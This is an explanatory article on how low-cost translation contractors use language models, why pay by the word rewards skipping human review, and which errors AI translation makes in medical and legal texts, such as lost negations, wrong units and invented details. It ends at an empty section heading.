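# Low-cost contractors' use of AI translation and its accuracy in medical, legal and business documents

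## How are professional documents translated, and where do language models come in?

Professional translation is the paid work of putting a document into another language for readers who have to rely on the result. Hospitals buy it for discharge instructions and consent forms, law firms for contracts and evidence, and companies for manuals and accounts. The organisation that orders the translation is the client, and the agency or freelancer that delivers it, often for a price per word, is the contractor. The contractor translates the source text (the original) into the target text (the translation).

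For most of the history of professional translation, a person wrote every sentence. Contractors can now get a fluent draft in seconds from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they do not always tell the client. Whether the client can rely on the translation depends on the model, the languages and, above all, who checks it before delivery.

### One document, from order to delivery

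A hospital might need a two-page sheet of discharge instructions translated into Vietnamese. An administrator uploads the English file to an agency, where a project manager counts the words, quotes a price and a deadline, and opens the file in a computer-assisted translation (CAT) tool. The tool splits the text into segments, usually sentences, and shows each one beside an empty box for the translation. It also searches a translation memory, a database of previously translated sentences, and offers any match it finds.

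The project manager then offers the job to a freelancer. Sometimes the agency subcontracts the job to a second agency, so the one the hospital pays may never have dealt with the translator. The freelancer fills the boxes and returns the file. In a careful agency, another linguist, the reviser, compares the Vietnamese with the English sentence by sentence. The project manager runs an automatic check for missing numbers and empty boxes, restores the layout and sends the sheet back. A nurse hands it to the patient, and quite possibly nobody on the ward can read it.

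A model can be used at any of these points. The agency can run the whole file through machine translation first, so that the freelancer receives boxes already filled in and corrects them. Many freelancers already work through online platforms with machine translation built in, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI* (2025). A freelancer hired to translate from scratch can paste the sheet into a chatbot and return the answer, and a reviser can have a chatbot compare the translation with the original. Some products can handle the whole process. *DATAmundi Tests AIDA Agents on General and Terminology-Constrained Translation* (Stasimioti, 2026) describes a set of AI agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own) that take a file from a CAT tool, translate it, correct and grade the translation, and return it complete. The hospital gets a Vietnamese sheet in every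 case, and a contractor paid by the word earns more per hour by finishing it sooner.

### Neural machine translation and LLM translation

Both kinds of system in use today are neural networks, and most use the transformer, a design originally developed for translation in 2017. The two kinds differ in their training data.

In the translation industry, neural machine translation usually means a system trained only to translate, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. Developers train it on parallel data, which consists of millions of sentences, each paired with a translation. The network receives a source sentence and predicts the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it gives the correct next token too low a probability, the training procedure slightly adjusts its internal weights. The trained network also translates new sentences one token at a time. Given "Take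 one tablet twice a day", it assigns a probability to every token that could begin the Vietnamese sentence and picks a likely one. It then picks each later token based on the English and the tokens already chosen, without checking whether the dose makes sense.

An LLM also produces text token by token, but its developers train it on a very large amount of general text, most of it without translations, and then train it to follow instructions. Translation is one of many tasks a user can request. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, explain that such a model does not need much parallel data for a given language pair. Some text in each language, plus any translations in the training data, typically gives reasonable quality. They add that output in languages with less text shows the influence of the dominant language. They suggest that a model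 asked for a typical breakfast in Urdu may well offer the equivalent of bacon and eggs, in perfectly good Urdu.

In practice, LLMs differ from conventional neural engines mainly in how much text and instruction the user can give them. A conventional engine usually works on a sentence or short passage and accepts few instructions. An LLM can take the whole discharge sheet at once, plus the hospital's glossary and a request to write for someone with little schooling. The same flexibility lets an LLM make changes nobody asked for, such as tidying up or completing the source text. Many LLMs also have a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering.

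Dedicated machine translation systems and LLMs are becoming harder to distinguish, because several companies now train LLMs further for translation. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, from Cohere, in *North Small Translate*, and write that machine translation has "almost fully transitioned" to LLMs.

### What people do with the output

Raw output is machine translation that no person has checked. In post-editing, a person compares raw output with the source text and corrects it. Light post-editing fixes errors and unintelligible passages but leaves clumsy wording alone, which is fine for an internal email that one colleague will read once. Full post-editing also corrects terminology, tone and style, until the text could pass for one that a translator wrote from scratch. Reading only the translation to see whether it flows is not post-editing, and a person who does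 this may miss errors such as a missing "not".

Developers use the term "post-editing" more loosely. Kocmi and colleagues use it for corrections made by either a human or another model. An agency that promises "post-edited" output is therefore not necessarily promising that a person will correct the translation, unless the contract says so.

In revision, a second person checks a translation against the source text, whether a person or a machine wrote the first version. A post-edited sheet can still go to a reviser, in which case two people have compared it with the English instead of one.

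For a certified translation, the translator or agency signs a statement that the translation is complete and accurate. Some countries also have sworn translators, who are appointed by a court or other authority and whose stamp gives a translation official standing. In both cases someone takes responsibility for the translation, but the usual statement does not cover how it was produced, and a language model may have written the first draft.

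How much of this a document needs depends on what is at stake. Moorkens and colleagues repeat Way's 2013 rule of thumb that the level of automation should fit the text's value, risk and shelf-life. A social media post that nobody will reread after a few hours can go out with little or no checking. They give hospital instructions for patients as an example of a text that needs significant human oversight.

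### How people judge a translation

Evaluators have long judged translations separately on adequacy, which is how much of the source text's meaning survives, and fluency, which is how natural the target text sounds. On the traditional five-point scales, adequacy runs from 5 (all of the meaning) to 1 (none of it), and fluency from 5 (flawless) to 1 (incomprehensible). A translation can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, if "Do not take ibuprofen" becomes an elegant Vietnamese sentence meaning "Take ibuprofen", the translation earns a 5 for fluency even though it reverses the instruction.

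A single grade also leaves open what went wrong. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the grade with a count. The evaluator marks each error, assigns it a type and a severity, and adds up penalty points. Projects set their own weights; a common choice is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Here is an invented result for a discharge sheet of 200 words, with the Vietnamese put back into English:

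| Source text | Target text | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take ibuprofen | Take ibuprofen | Accuracy: omission | Critical | 25 |
| Return to the clinic on Monday | Return to the hospital on Monday | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| Drink plenty of water | Drink water in a plentiful way | Fluency: awkward style | Minor | 1 |

The sheet has 31 penalty points in 200 words, so one common formula scores it at 1 − 31/200 = 0.845, or 84.5 out of 100. Without the ibuprofen error, it would score 97. The list of errors is more useful to a hospital than the total, because a sheet with 31 awkward phrases would also score 84.5, even though a patient could follow it safely.

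Full MQM takes time, so researchers often use a shorter method, error span annotation (ESA). The evaluator highlights each error and rates it minor or major, without naming its type, and then gives the whole translation a score from 0 to 100.

Human scores of translation quality are noisy. For *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Chinese company Tencent's translation models, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points. When the researchers used the scores to pick the better of two translations, the average annotator agreed with a panel of experts only 54.7 percent of the time, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores. Using qualified annotators and giving them enough time seems to help. *Refined Assessment for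 Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a second round of judging on a sample of translations from a 2024 competition. The original ESA scores for that sample had left seven of eight systems statistically indistinguishable, but the second round could tell more of them apart.

Developers have turned to LLMs as judges of translation because human evaluation is expensive and inconsistent. The judge model receives the source text and the translation, lists the errors it finds and gives a score. Zheng and colleagues found that their AI judge was much more consistent than people from one run to the next. It matched the experts 59.9 percent of the time, which is above the human average but still leaves a lot of disagreement.

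### Where the best models stand in late 2026

The standard public comparison of translation systems is the yearly evaluation at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers release documents the systems have not seen, developers submit their systems' translations, and people judge them. The 2025 round offered 30 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 won most often in the human judging, with an OpenAI model second, and that the neural engines, including Google Translate and DeepL, ranked below the LLMs on every task.

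Newer models have since been run on the 2026 test set. Zheng and colleagues used AI judges to produce the scores below, which cover 20 language pairs and are separate from WMT's human evaluation. All the LLMs in the table ran in thinking mode.

| System | Score from DeepSeek and Qwen judges | Score from an OpenAI judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.3 | 83.5 |
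| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |

The order at the top is not very reliable, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads only in the column where it is one of the two judges. The gap between the LLMs and Microsoft's engine is more reliable, since it is at least 12 points in both columns. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere also ran an AI-judged comparison on WMT26, on a scale that may not match Tencent's. Google Translate got 68.2, DeepL's NextGen model 81.4 and Cohere's own model 83.6. The paper discloses that its lead author also helps organise WMT. A contractor's choice of tool clearly matters, and a contractor who says only that they "used AI" has not told the client which tool it was.

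These scores are not percentages of correct sentences, and a model that scores in the nineties can still make many errors. Tencent's own Hy-MT3 averaged 91.3 on 5,000 samples of real-world text, yet the AI judges marked a mistranslation in 31.8 percent of them. Hy-MT3 is small and scores below the leaders in the table, so its mistranslation rate should not be applied to them.

Comparisons with human translators now often favour the machine, at least on test sets like these. After the 2024 round, the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) still said that machine translation was not solved yet. The re-judging in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* ranked machines above the human translation on accuracy, though different scoring methods produced different rankings. On the 2026 test set, the AI judge described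 in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked post-edited machine translation above translation that people wrote from scratch. The researchers suggest that the post-edited texts may simply be more polished, or that an AI judge may be lenient towards wording that stays close to the source text. The human standard for comparison is also changing, because WMT (2026) told participants that any reference translations it supplied would be post-edited or automatically selected machine output.

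The hospital would also have to check whether WMT tests anything like its sheet. WMT's announced list for 2026 has 23 language pairs, 19 of them from English into languages such as German, Japanese, Russian, Egyptian Arabic, Kazakh and Icelandic. No pair goes into English, and the list omits English to Vietnamese, Spanish, French and Somali. The organisers named news, social media and spoken dialogue as the text types; in 2025 they also included literary texts. A system can do very well on all of these without being tested on dosage tables or indemnity clauses.

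## Why do low-cost contractors rely on language models, and how would a client know?

Low-cost contractors rely on language models because a draft costs almost nothing, while a person's time is still expensive. The cheapest option is therefore to deliver the draft without human review, and many clients have no way of noticing. A contractor can make money this way without knowing how well the model handles dosage tables.

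### What a thousand words cost

The most detailed recent prices come from Belgium, where Girletti and Lefer surveyed 176 freelancers in the summer of 2024 for *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025). The table gives the average rates for English to French, converted to rates per thousand words.

| Service | Average for 1,000 words | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, hired directly by the client | €130 | €70–180 |
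| Translation, hired by an agency | €90 | €50–120 |
| Post-editing, hired by an agency | €50 | €40–70 |
| Revision, hired by an agency | €30 | €30–40 |

The averages are rough because each row covers only 6 to 12 freelancers. They show what the freelancer receives, so a hospital that goes through an agency pays the agency's margin on top.

Machine translation is a tiny part of the bill. Cloud translation services usually charge by the character, and a thousand English words come to about 6,000 characters. At an illustrative price of $20 per million characters, the raw output costs 12 cents, or nothing if the contractor uses a free chatbot.

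Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) gives prices of $50 to $150 per thousand words for post-editing and $150 to $300 for human translation. These are second-hand figures from a blog, but the discount for post-editing is broadly similar to that in Belgium.

Low-end translation jobs in China pay 30 or 40 yuan (roughly $5) per thousand characters, according to *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu based on interviews with four translators. Ordinary rates are now 150 to 200 yuan or less, while high-end written work paid 350 to 500 yuan in 2017. Many agencies there have switched to having a person proofread an AI draft.

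A contractor who offers a finished translation at 3 cents a word is charging about what Belgian freelancers get for revision alone. Nobody on Belgian wages could translate a text from scratch and have a second person check it at that price, though someone with much lower living costs possibly could. A low price is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the contractor used a language model. A high price is also weak evidence of human translation, because the client rarely sees how much of it reaches the person doing the work.

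### Why pay by the word rewards skipping the check

Suppose a contractor starts from raw AI output and the client pays her 3 cents a word however carefully she checks it. She might get through 500 words an hour and earn $15 if she compares every sentence with the source text, or 2,000 words an hour and earn $60 if she only skims the translation.

A contractor who is paid $300 to translate 10,000 words might spend 20 hours checking the translation carefully or 5 hours skimming it. Skimming frees 15 hours, worth $225 at the $15 an hour she earns when she checks carefully. If the worst consequence of a serious error is a full refund, skimming still pays unless the chance of having to refund the job is above 75 percent (225 divided by 300). That chance is surely much lower when the client cannot read the translation. This calculation leaves out repeat business, lawsuits and professional pride,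 which keep many contractors careful.

Agencies prefer to pay for post-editing by the word. Girletti and Lefer's respondents reported word rates for agency post-editing 63 times and hourly rates 9 times, although 59 of the 81 who gave an opinion thought hourly pay was best for this work. The two who charged agencies by the hour for English to French averaged €25. At the usual rate of 5 cents a word, a post-editor would have to correct 500 words an hour to earn the same amount.

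A good machine draft lets post-editors work faster and earn more. A bad one slows them down, usually at the same rate, so they earn the least for their time on the texts that most need careful checking. Respondents complained that they often got poor machine output without warning or extra pay.

Discounts make this worse. Agencies commonly pay less for sentences that resemble something in the translation memory, and some respondents said agencies expected them to post-edit certain segments for free. Translators have no financial reason to read those unpaid segments, even if one contains a drug's dose.

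### Falling rates and lost work

In Belgium, agency rates for translation have stayed at about 10 euro cents a word since 2018, so inflation has cut their real value. Average rates from direct clients fell from 13 cents to 12 over the same period. Of the freelancers who post-edit for agencies, 21 percent were satisfied with what they earned from it, the lowest figure in the survey.

Some agencies have cut rates much more sharply. One translator told CIOL, the Chartered Institute of Linguists in London, that the agency behind most of their work had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier and now wanted another cut. This is a single comment, but it is consistent with wider surveys. ITI (2026), the British Institute of Translation and Interpreting, reported on a survey in which only a quarter of translators felt that their pay was fair for their experience. BeTranslated's *Most Profitable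 Languages for Translators in 2026*, a blog post by a translation agency, cites a 2024 Society of Authors survey in which 36 percent of translators had already lost work to AI and 43 percent had lost income.

*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of members of the province's professional association. Many reported lost work, clients who insisted on AI tools and a shift from translation to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4 percent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and 52.8 percent were not. The British translators were more settled, with 66 percent expecting to stay for at least five years, according to ITI.

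Most of these respondents are established professionals, so job postings on freelance platforms are probably a better guide to low-cost contractors. Another Huxiu (虎嗅网) article, *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), reports a count by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million jobs posted on Upwork in 2025. Translation postings fell by 20 percent, writing by 32 percent and IT by 27 percent. Upwork's management has acknowledged that AI is hitting contracts of $500 or less. In the first half of 2026, entry-level jobs on the platform fell by 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the market as a whole.

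Clients presumably now do many of those small jobs themselves, since they can paste an ordinary letter into ChatGPT. Low-cost contractors are competing with a tool their clients already have, and they would struggle to match its price without using the same tool.

### How much of this goes undeclared?

Using AI is normal in the translation industry. ATC, the trade association of British translation companies, says in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that AI use among them is almost universal, though some use it much more than others. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) cites an industry report in which technology alone delivers nearly 30 percent of translation jobs in China, and about another 40 percent are post-edited machine translation. There, 99.1 percent of professional translators work with machines in some way. None of this is improper if the client knows. A company that wants the gist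 of 500 customer reviews may order raw machine output on purpose.

There is no good figure for how often contractors use AI without telling the client. The Belgian survey comes closest, because Girletti and Lefer asked freelancers how often they sold post-editing as translation, meaning that they used machine translation without telling the client and charged the full translation rate.

| Answer | Share of 176 freelancers |
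|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| Rarely | 15% |
| Sometimes | 12% |
| Often | 10% |
| Systematically | 2% |

About 39 percent admitted to doing it at least occasionally, and the true figure for this group is probably higher. Several people who answered "never" added in the comments that they used machine translation for some segments, or used DeepL to speed up a draft, but did not call it post-editing. People also tend to under-report behaviour that might look bad.

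The 39 percent figure still shouldn't be applied to low-cost contractors, because the respondents had worked in the industry for 16.5 years on average and 68 percent belonged to a professional association. They answered in mid-2024, when the models were weaker than they are now. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not of documents. When a freelancer works through an agency, the agency is her client. If she doesn't tell it that she used a language model, it may tell the hospital in good faith that a human translated the discharge sheet.

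The danger to a patient comes from a translator not checking the machine draft, which is a separate problem from not telling the client about it. A translator who hides the use of a machine draft but compares every line with the source text has misled the client about the method and perhaps overcharged, but the translation may be excellent.

### The Open Knowledge Association

Wikipedia offers an unusually well-documented case of cheap LLM translation, where outsiders can compare a translation with its original. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit, pays monthly stipends to people who translate Wikipedia articles between language editions. OKA says on its website that it uses LLMs "to automate most of the work". About 80 translators published 10,000 articles over three years, according to *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post by OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann.

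The translators, most of whom had never edited Wikipedia before being recruited, follow OKA's public *Instructions for editors*. A translator picks an article, copies its source code into Claude or ChatGPT with a prompt, pastes the answer into a draft page and proofreads it. The recommended prompt tells the model not to add text or drop any paragraph of references. The instructions say that LLMs translate more than 90 percent of the text correctly, so translators should spend their time proofreading and checking sources. One heading reads "Perfect is the enemy of good". The instructions also warn that models in rare cases invent content, and that translators who publish it risk losing their Wikipedia accounts.

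The pay is low. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* quotes a job advertisement that offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for someone working the full 40. The job called for 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size.

OKA studied its own work in late 2025, with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss branch of the Wikimedia movement. It compared the AI drafts of 119 articles with the published versions, covering 10 language pairs and 1,068 hours of work. Translators had changed 27 percent of the AI-generated text. Of their corrections, 74 percent fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the other 26 percent fixed weaknesses already in the original article. Between 5 and 6 percent of the errors altered the meaning. Zimmermann concludes in the post that this output cannot be published without review.

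The 5 to 6 percent is a share of the errors, not of the text. If an article needed 40 corrections, about two would have fixed a change of meaning, and the rest would have dealt with things like style, links or formatting. Zimmermann does not give the number of errors per article, so readers cannot work out a rate per page. The study also counts only the errors that the translators corrected, not any they missed.

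Other people found some of the errors they missed. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked a reference in a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of French nobles and found that the cited book page did not mention the family. To avoid cherry-picking, Lebleu then spot-checked the first few translations on a list. Some had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and an article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the text. On a Wikipedia discussion page, editors complained that many of the translators had very poor English and did not read through their own work.

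The editors allowed OKA to continue but set rules for blocking its translators. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that its sources do not support will be blocked without further notice if another case turns up. Other editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

Zimmermann accepted that there had been errors but denied that OKA's incentives had caused them. He told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota, and that senior editors review samples. He said some of the bad cases involved unusually high output for the hours worked, which in hindsight was a warning sign, and he attributed the high output to individual enthusiasm. In the post, he adds that editors had flagged well under 1 percent of the 10,000 articles for problems of this kind. In the worst case, he writes,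 a translator had added material that was not in the source, with an irrelevant citation, and the AI draft had made the bad decision easier to overlook.

OKA has since barred translators from translating a sentence unless they have checked by hand that its cited sources support it. It is also testing a comparison by another LLM, in addition to the human review, and considering peer review before publication.

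Both sides have a point, but neither has established an error rate. The figure of "well under 1 percent" is a minimum, because articles that nobody flagged may never have been checked, and Lebleu's spot check covered only a handful. The study's own figures also raise doubts about OKA's incentives. Translators in the study spent 1,068 hours on 119 articles, or about nine hours each, which works out to four or five articles in a 40-hour week. The advertisement asked for at least five and as many as 20, and 20 would leave two hours for each. Short articles take less time, and Zimmermann says there was no quota, but a new recruit reading the advertisement could reasonably conclude that speed mattered.

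The case also shows that hourly pay does not guarantee careful review. OKA had removed the direct reward for skimming, told its translators to review everything and warned them about invented content, but some still published text they clearly had not read.

### A client who cannot read the translation

OKA's mistakes came to light because translations on Wikipedia get unusually close scrutiny. The original articles are public, the translators have to disclose that OKA pays them, and volunteers who read both languages are willing to check sources, including a page in a book about French nobles. A hospital that orders a discharge sheet in Vietnamese usually has none of these advantages.

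The administrator can check that the sheet has two pages, that the headings are in the right places and that the numbers match, but she can't tell whether the translation left out the "not" in "Do not take ibuprofen". The patient reads only the Vietnamese, so he would have no reason to complain unless he knew the English instruction or already knew that he shouldn't take ibuprofen. If he takes it and falls ill, the hospital may never connect the illness with the translation.

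Machine translation used to be awkward enough that any native speaker could tell something was wrong, even without seeing the source text. LLMs mostly write fluent sentences, so readers have largely lost this warning sign.

Economists call a service like translation a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example. A client who gets two quotes, at 3 cents and 10 cents a word, cannot tell whether the more expensive translation is any better, so she has little reason to choose it. Careful contractors then have to lower their standards, find clients who can judge their work, or leave the market, even if every client cares about quality.

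### Can a detector or an edit log reveal machine use?

AI detectors estimate from patterns in a text whether a language model wrote it. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, which runs courses for new Wikipedia editors, checked its participants' edits with a detector called Pangram. In the second half of 2025, Pangram raised 1,406 alerts, 314 of them for edits to live articles. The staff were looking for prose that a chatbot had composed, and they used the alerts to trigger emails and conversations with the participants.

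AI translation is harder to detect than other AI-generated text. The source text fixes what each sentence says and in what order, which probably leaves less of the model's style for a detector to pick up. A contractor can also ask the chatbot for a plainer style or reword a few sentences by hand.

The more basic problem is that even a correct result from a detector would not tell the client whether anyone had reviewed the translation. Translators in OKA's study reviewed the AI text and changed 27 percent of it, leaving 73 percent as the machine had written it. A good detector should flag those articles, but it should also flag an article that nobody had read, because the wording is mostly the same in both.

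Edit logs are more useful because they record how the translator worked. Many computer-assisted translation (CAT) tools can store when a translator opened each segment, how long it stayed open and what changed. If the log shows 2,000 words confirmed in ten minutes, nobody compared them with the source text. A whole paragraph appearing at once suggests that the translator pasted it in from elsewhere.

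Logs are also imperfect evidence of careful review. A translator may leave a segment unchanged because she read it carefully and found it correct, and a long time on a segment may only mean that she took a break. A contractor who knows that the client will check the log can leave the file open for a few hours. Even an accurate log shows only that someone spent time on the text, and reviewers who spend that time still miss errors. The client also needs access to the log, which a contractor has no reason to provide unless the contract requires it.

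The crudest version of this check often needs no log. OKA's translators record their hours for each article, and in hindsight, high output for the hours spent pointed to some of the worst cases. A client can do a similar calculation with the delivery time. At 500 words an hour, one person needs 20 hours to check a 10,000-word contract. If the client sends it at five in the afternoon and gets it back at nine the next morning, 16 hours later, one person did not check it all at that speed. An agency could have split it among four people overnight, and the client can ask for their names.

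## What mistakes do language models make in translation, and why are they hard to see?

Some of the worst mistakes in machine translation are in sentences that read well, so anyone checking a draft has to know what to look for. Professional translators described several to the BBC in October 2026, and Colliander (2026) reported their examples on the Swedish news site Realtid in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) catalogues errors in medical translations from English into Amharic and Tigrinya, languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea with little digital text to train on.

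Nigatu and colleagues ran 500 sentences per language through Google Translate, half from World Health Organization pages and half from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical risk it carried, and a bilingual physician checked their judgements. The team sorted the errors into six types: medical terms, omissions, words with several senses, word order and tense, figurative language, and measurement units.

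Google Translate failed to keep the meaning in 46.6 percent of the discharge sentences and 38.5 percent of the general health sentences. These rates do not show how often it fails on ordinary medical text, because the researchers chose sentences to get a wide range of errors. They selected partly by the number of medical terms, and they made sure to include sentences that changed a lot when Google Translate translated them into the target language and back into English. Because of this selection, and because the researchers did not test an LLM as a translator, the study's examples are more useful than its rates.

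### Wrong technical terms

In Tigrinya, Google Translate consistently turned "antibiotic" into "insecticide". In the translation of one sentence addressed to a patient, he had received insecticide through a drip and was going home with more to take by mouth. "Gonorrhea" became "diabetes", and in Amharic "antivenom" became "anti-nutrients". Medical terms and descriptions of procedures accounted for most of the errors rated high-risk or life-threatening.

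Language models make similar mistakes with legal terms. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, told the BBC that an AI translation had turned "le demandeur", the claimant in a lawsuit, into "the requester". In everyday French a *demandeur* is anyone who asks for something, so the choice is understandable, but an English reader might not realise that the "requester" is the person suing.

A model learns a term from the examples in its training data. If the term is rare, or appears mostly in its everyday sense, the model has little evidence for the specialist translation but still has to produce a word. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models translated 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, and specialists scored the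 results with MQM. Passages from a general work averaged 95.2 out of 100, and those from a book of drug recipes averaged 79.9.

Two recipe passages with many rare terms pulled the second average down, while the other recipes scored within 4 points of the general work. Scores fell as terms became rarer, with a correlation of −0.97 (−1 is the strongest possible), though this rests on 20 passages at most. The passages were in Ancient Greek, but the pattern matters for modern documents too. A reviewer who samples an easy paragraph may conclude that the whole translation is good and miss errors in the paragraph with the drug names.

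Language models also make mistakes with the names of people and places, which accounted for more than half of all errors recorded in *Cultivar* (2026), a benchmark for adapting texts to different regions. Models can also leave abbreviations untranslated. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translators noted that Google Translate had left "PCP" (primary care provider) in English in a Portuguese sheet.

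A model may not follow a glossary even when the client supplies one. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish, in which systems received hints or a glossary from experts. The models still followed expert terminology much less well than human experts did.

### Missing words and lost negations

The study by Nigatu and colleagues includes an English instruction for a patient to take 500 mg of oral amoxicillin twice a day for seven days. The Amharic translation kept the dose, frequency and duration but left out "amoxicillin". In a sentence about untreated syphilis leading to "adverse birth outcomes", the translation dropped "adverse", so syphilis seemed to lead to births.

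Models can leave things out because nothing in the usual process checks that each source word has been accounted for. The model keeps adding a likely next token until the most likely choice is to stop. If a sentence is grammatical without a drug's name, the translation can omit the name and still look complete.

Small omissions can be the most harmful because they can reverse the meaning of an instruction. Google Translate turned "strict non-weight bearing", an instruction to keep all weight off an injured limb, into "strict weight bearing", a clear instruction to do the opposite. Standard training penalizes a wrong prediction on a word like "non" or "not" no more than one on any other token.

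LLMs also omit text, and some do it far more than others. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common type of major error was omission or truncation. Grok 4.3 had 48 such cases, plus 13 in which it lost or reversed a negation. GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any type among its translations flagged as outliers.

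The type of text matters too. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) found far fewer omissions than mistranslations in translations from English into Czech and German, both by Gemini 2.5 and by human translators.

A shorter translation can be as good as a longer one because good translators leave out words that the target language doesn't need. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* therefore instructs annotators not to mark every omission as an error. Reviewers have to judge whether each omission is an error, which takes longer than counting omissions.

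### Wrong numbers and units

Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, told the BBC about an AI translation that changed "μ", the symbol for "micro", to "milli". This error would turn a prescription for 50 micrograms into one for 50 milligrams, a thousand times the intended dose. An automatic check for missing numbers would not catch the error, because the 50 is still there.

Nigatu and colleagues found the same kind of error in a sentence about when a patient should tell the doctor about a change in weight. Google Translate turned "5 pounds" into "5 kilograms", which is about 11 pounds. This is probably because Amharic and Tigrinya texts usually give weights in kilograms, which makes "kilograms" the more probable word, while the system copies the 5 because converting it would take arithmetic. DeepL made a similar error with a maths problem in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on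 Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026). In the Slovene translation, it changed feet and cubic feet to metres and cubic metres, which ruined the calculation.

Punctuation can also change a number's value. The figure 123.456 is a little over 123 in English but more than 123,000 in German, where the full stop separates thousands. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five models on numbers, dates and times, giving separate credit for the right value and the right format. When simply told to translate numbers from English into German, the best model scored 92.2 percent and the worst 22.0 percent. Adding the formatting rules to the prompt raised the average across all the tests only from 50.3 to 53.3 percent.

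All five models are small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer, so their scores do not apply to the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini. The scores are relevant when a contractor runs a free model at home to save money or to keep a client's files off the internet.

### The wrong sense of an ambiguous word

Many everyday words have a second meaning in medicine. A discharge sentence in Nigatu and colleagues' set reported no bright red blood in the patient's stool, and Google Translate translated "stool" with the Amharic word for a small chair. In another sentence, it turned an aim to "wean down this medication" into one to "cut off breasts". The researchers suggest that the medical senses are too rare in the training data for these languages.

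Baltié's second example also involves an ambiguous word. French legal documents often identify a woman as "Madame X, épouse Y", meaning that she is married to Y. *Épouse* can be the noun "wife" or a form of the verb "to marry", and the AI translation described X as marrying Y rather than already being married. This could mislead a reader in a case that depends on when a couple married.

Reasoning before translating does not always prevent such errors. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, examined the intermediate text that two small models wrote before answering. When translating "a chick's down" into Spanish, one model chose *plumilla* (a quill or pen nib) in its reasoning instead of *plumón* (soft feathers), and the mistake carried over into the translation. Small corrections to reasoning errors of this kind made little difference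 to the quality of the translations. Reading the model's reasoning and finding it sensible is therefore not a substitute for checking the translation.

### Invented content

Translation researchers use "hallucination" for output that may be fluent but is unfaithful to the source text (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, *HAT*, 2026). In practice, the word often refers to added material. In an example from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" added that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

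An LLM learns to continue text plausibly, so it can add details that the source lacks, such as the name of a shop in a Chinese sentence about buying a gadget. The instruction to translate makes such additions unlikely but doesn't rule them out. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), which draws on problems from commercial translation work, describes models that open with a phrase like "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian". That kind of addition is easy to spot, but a wrong shop or an extra symptom is harder to notice.

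LLMs can add details even when the task is to make a text clearer. Nigatu and colleagues had the LLM Llama 4 paraphrase English sentences before Google Translate translated them. The paraphrase correctly converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms. Another sentence mentioned a "stump" without naming the limb, and the same procedure produced "remaining part of your hand".

### Where the figure of 33 to 60 percent comes from

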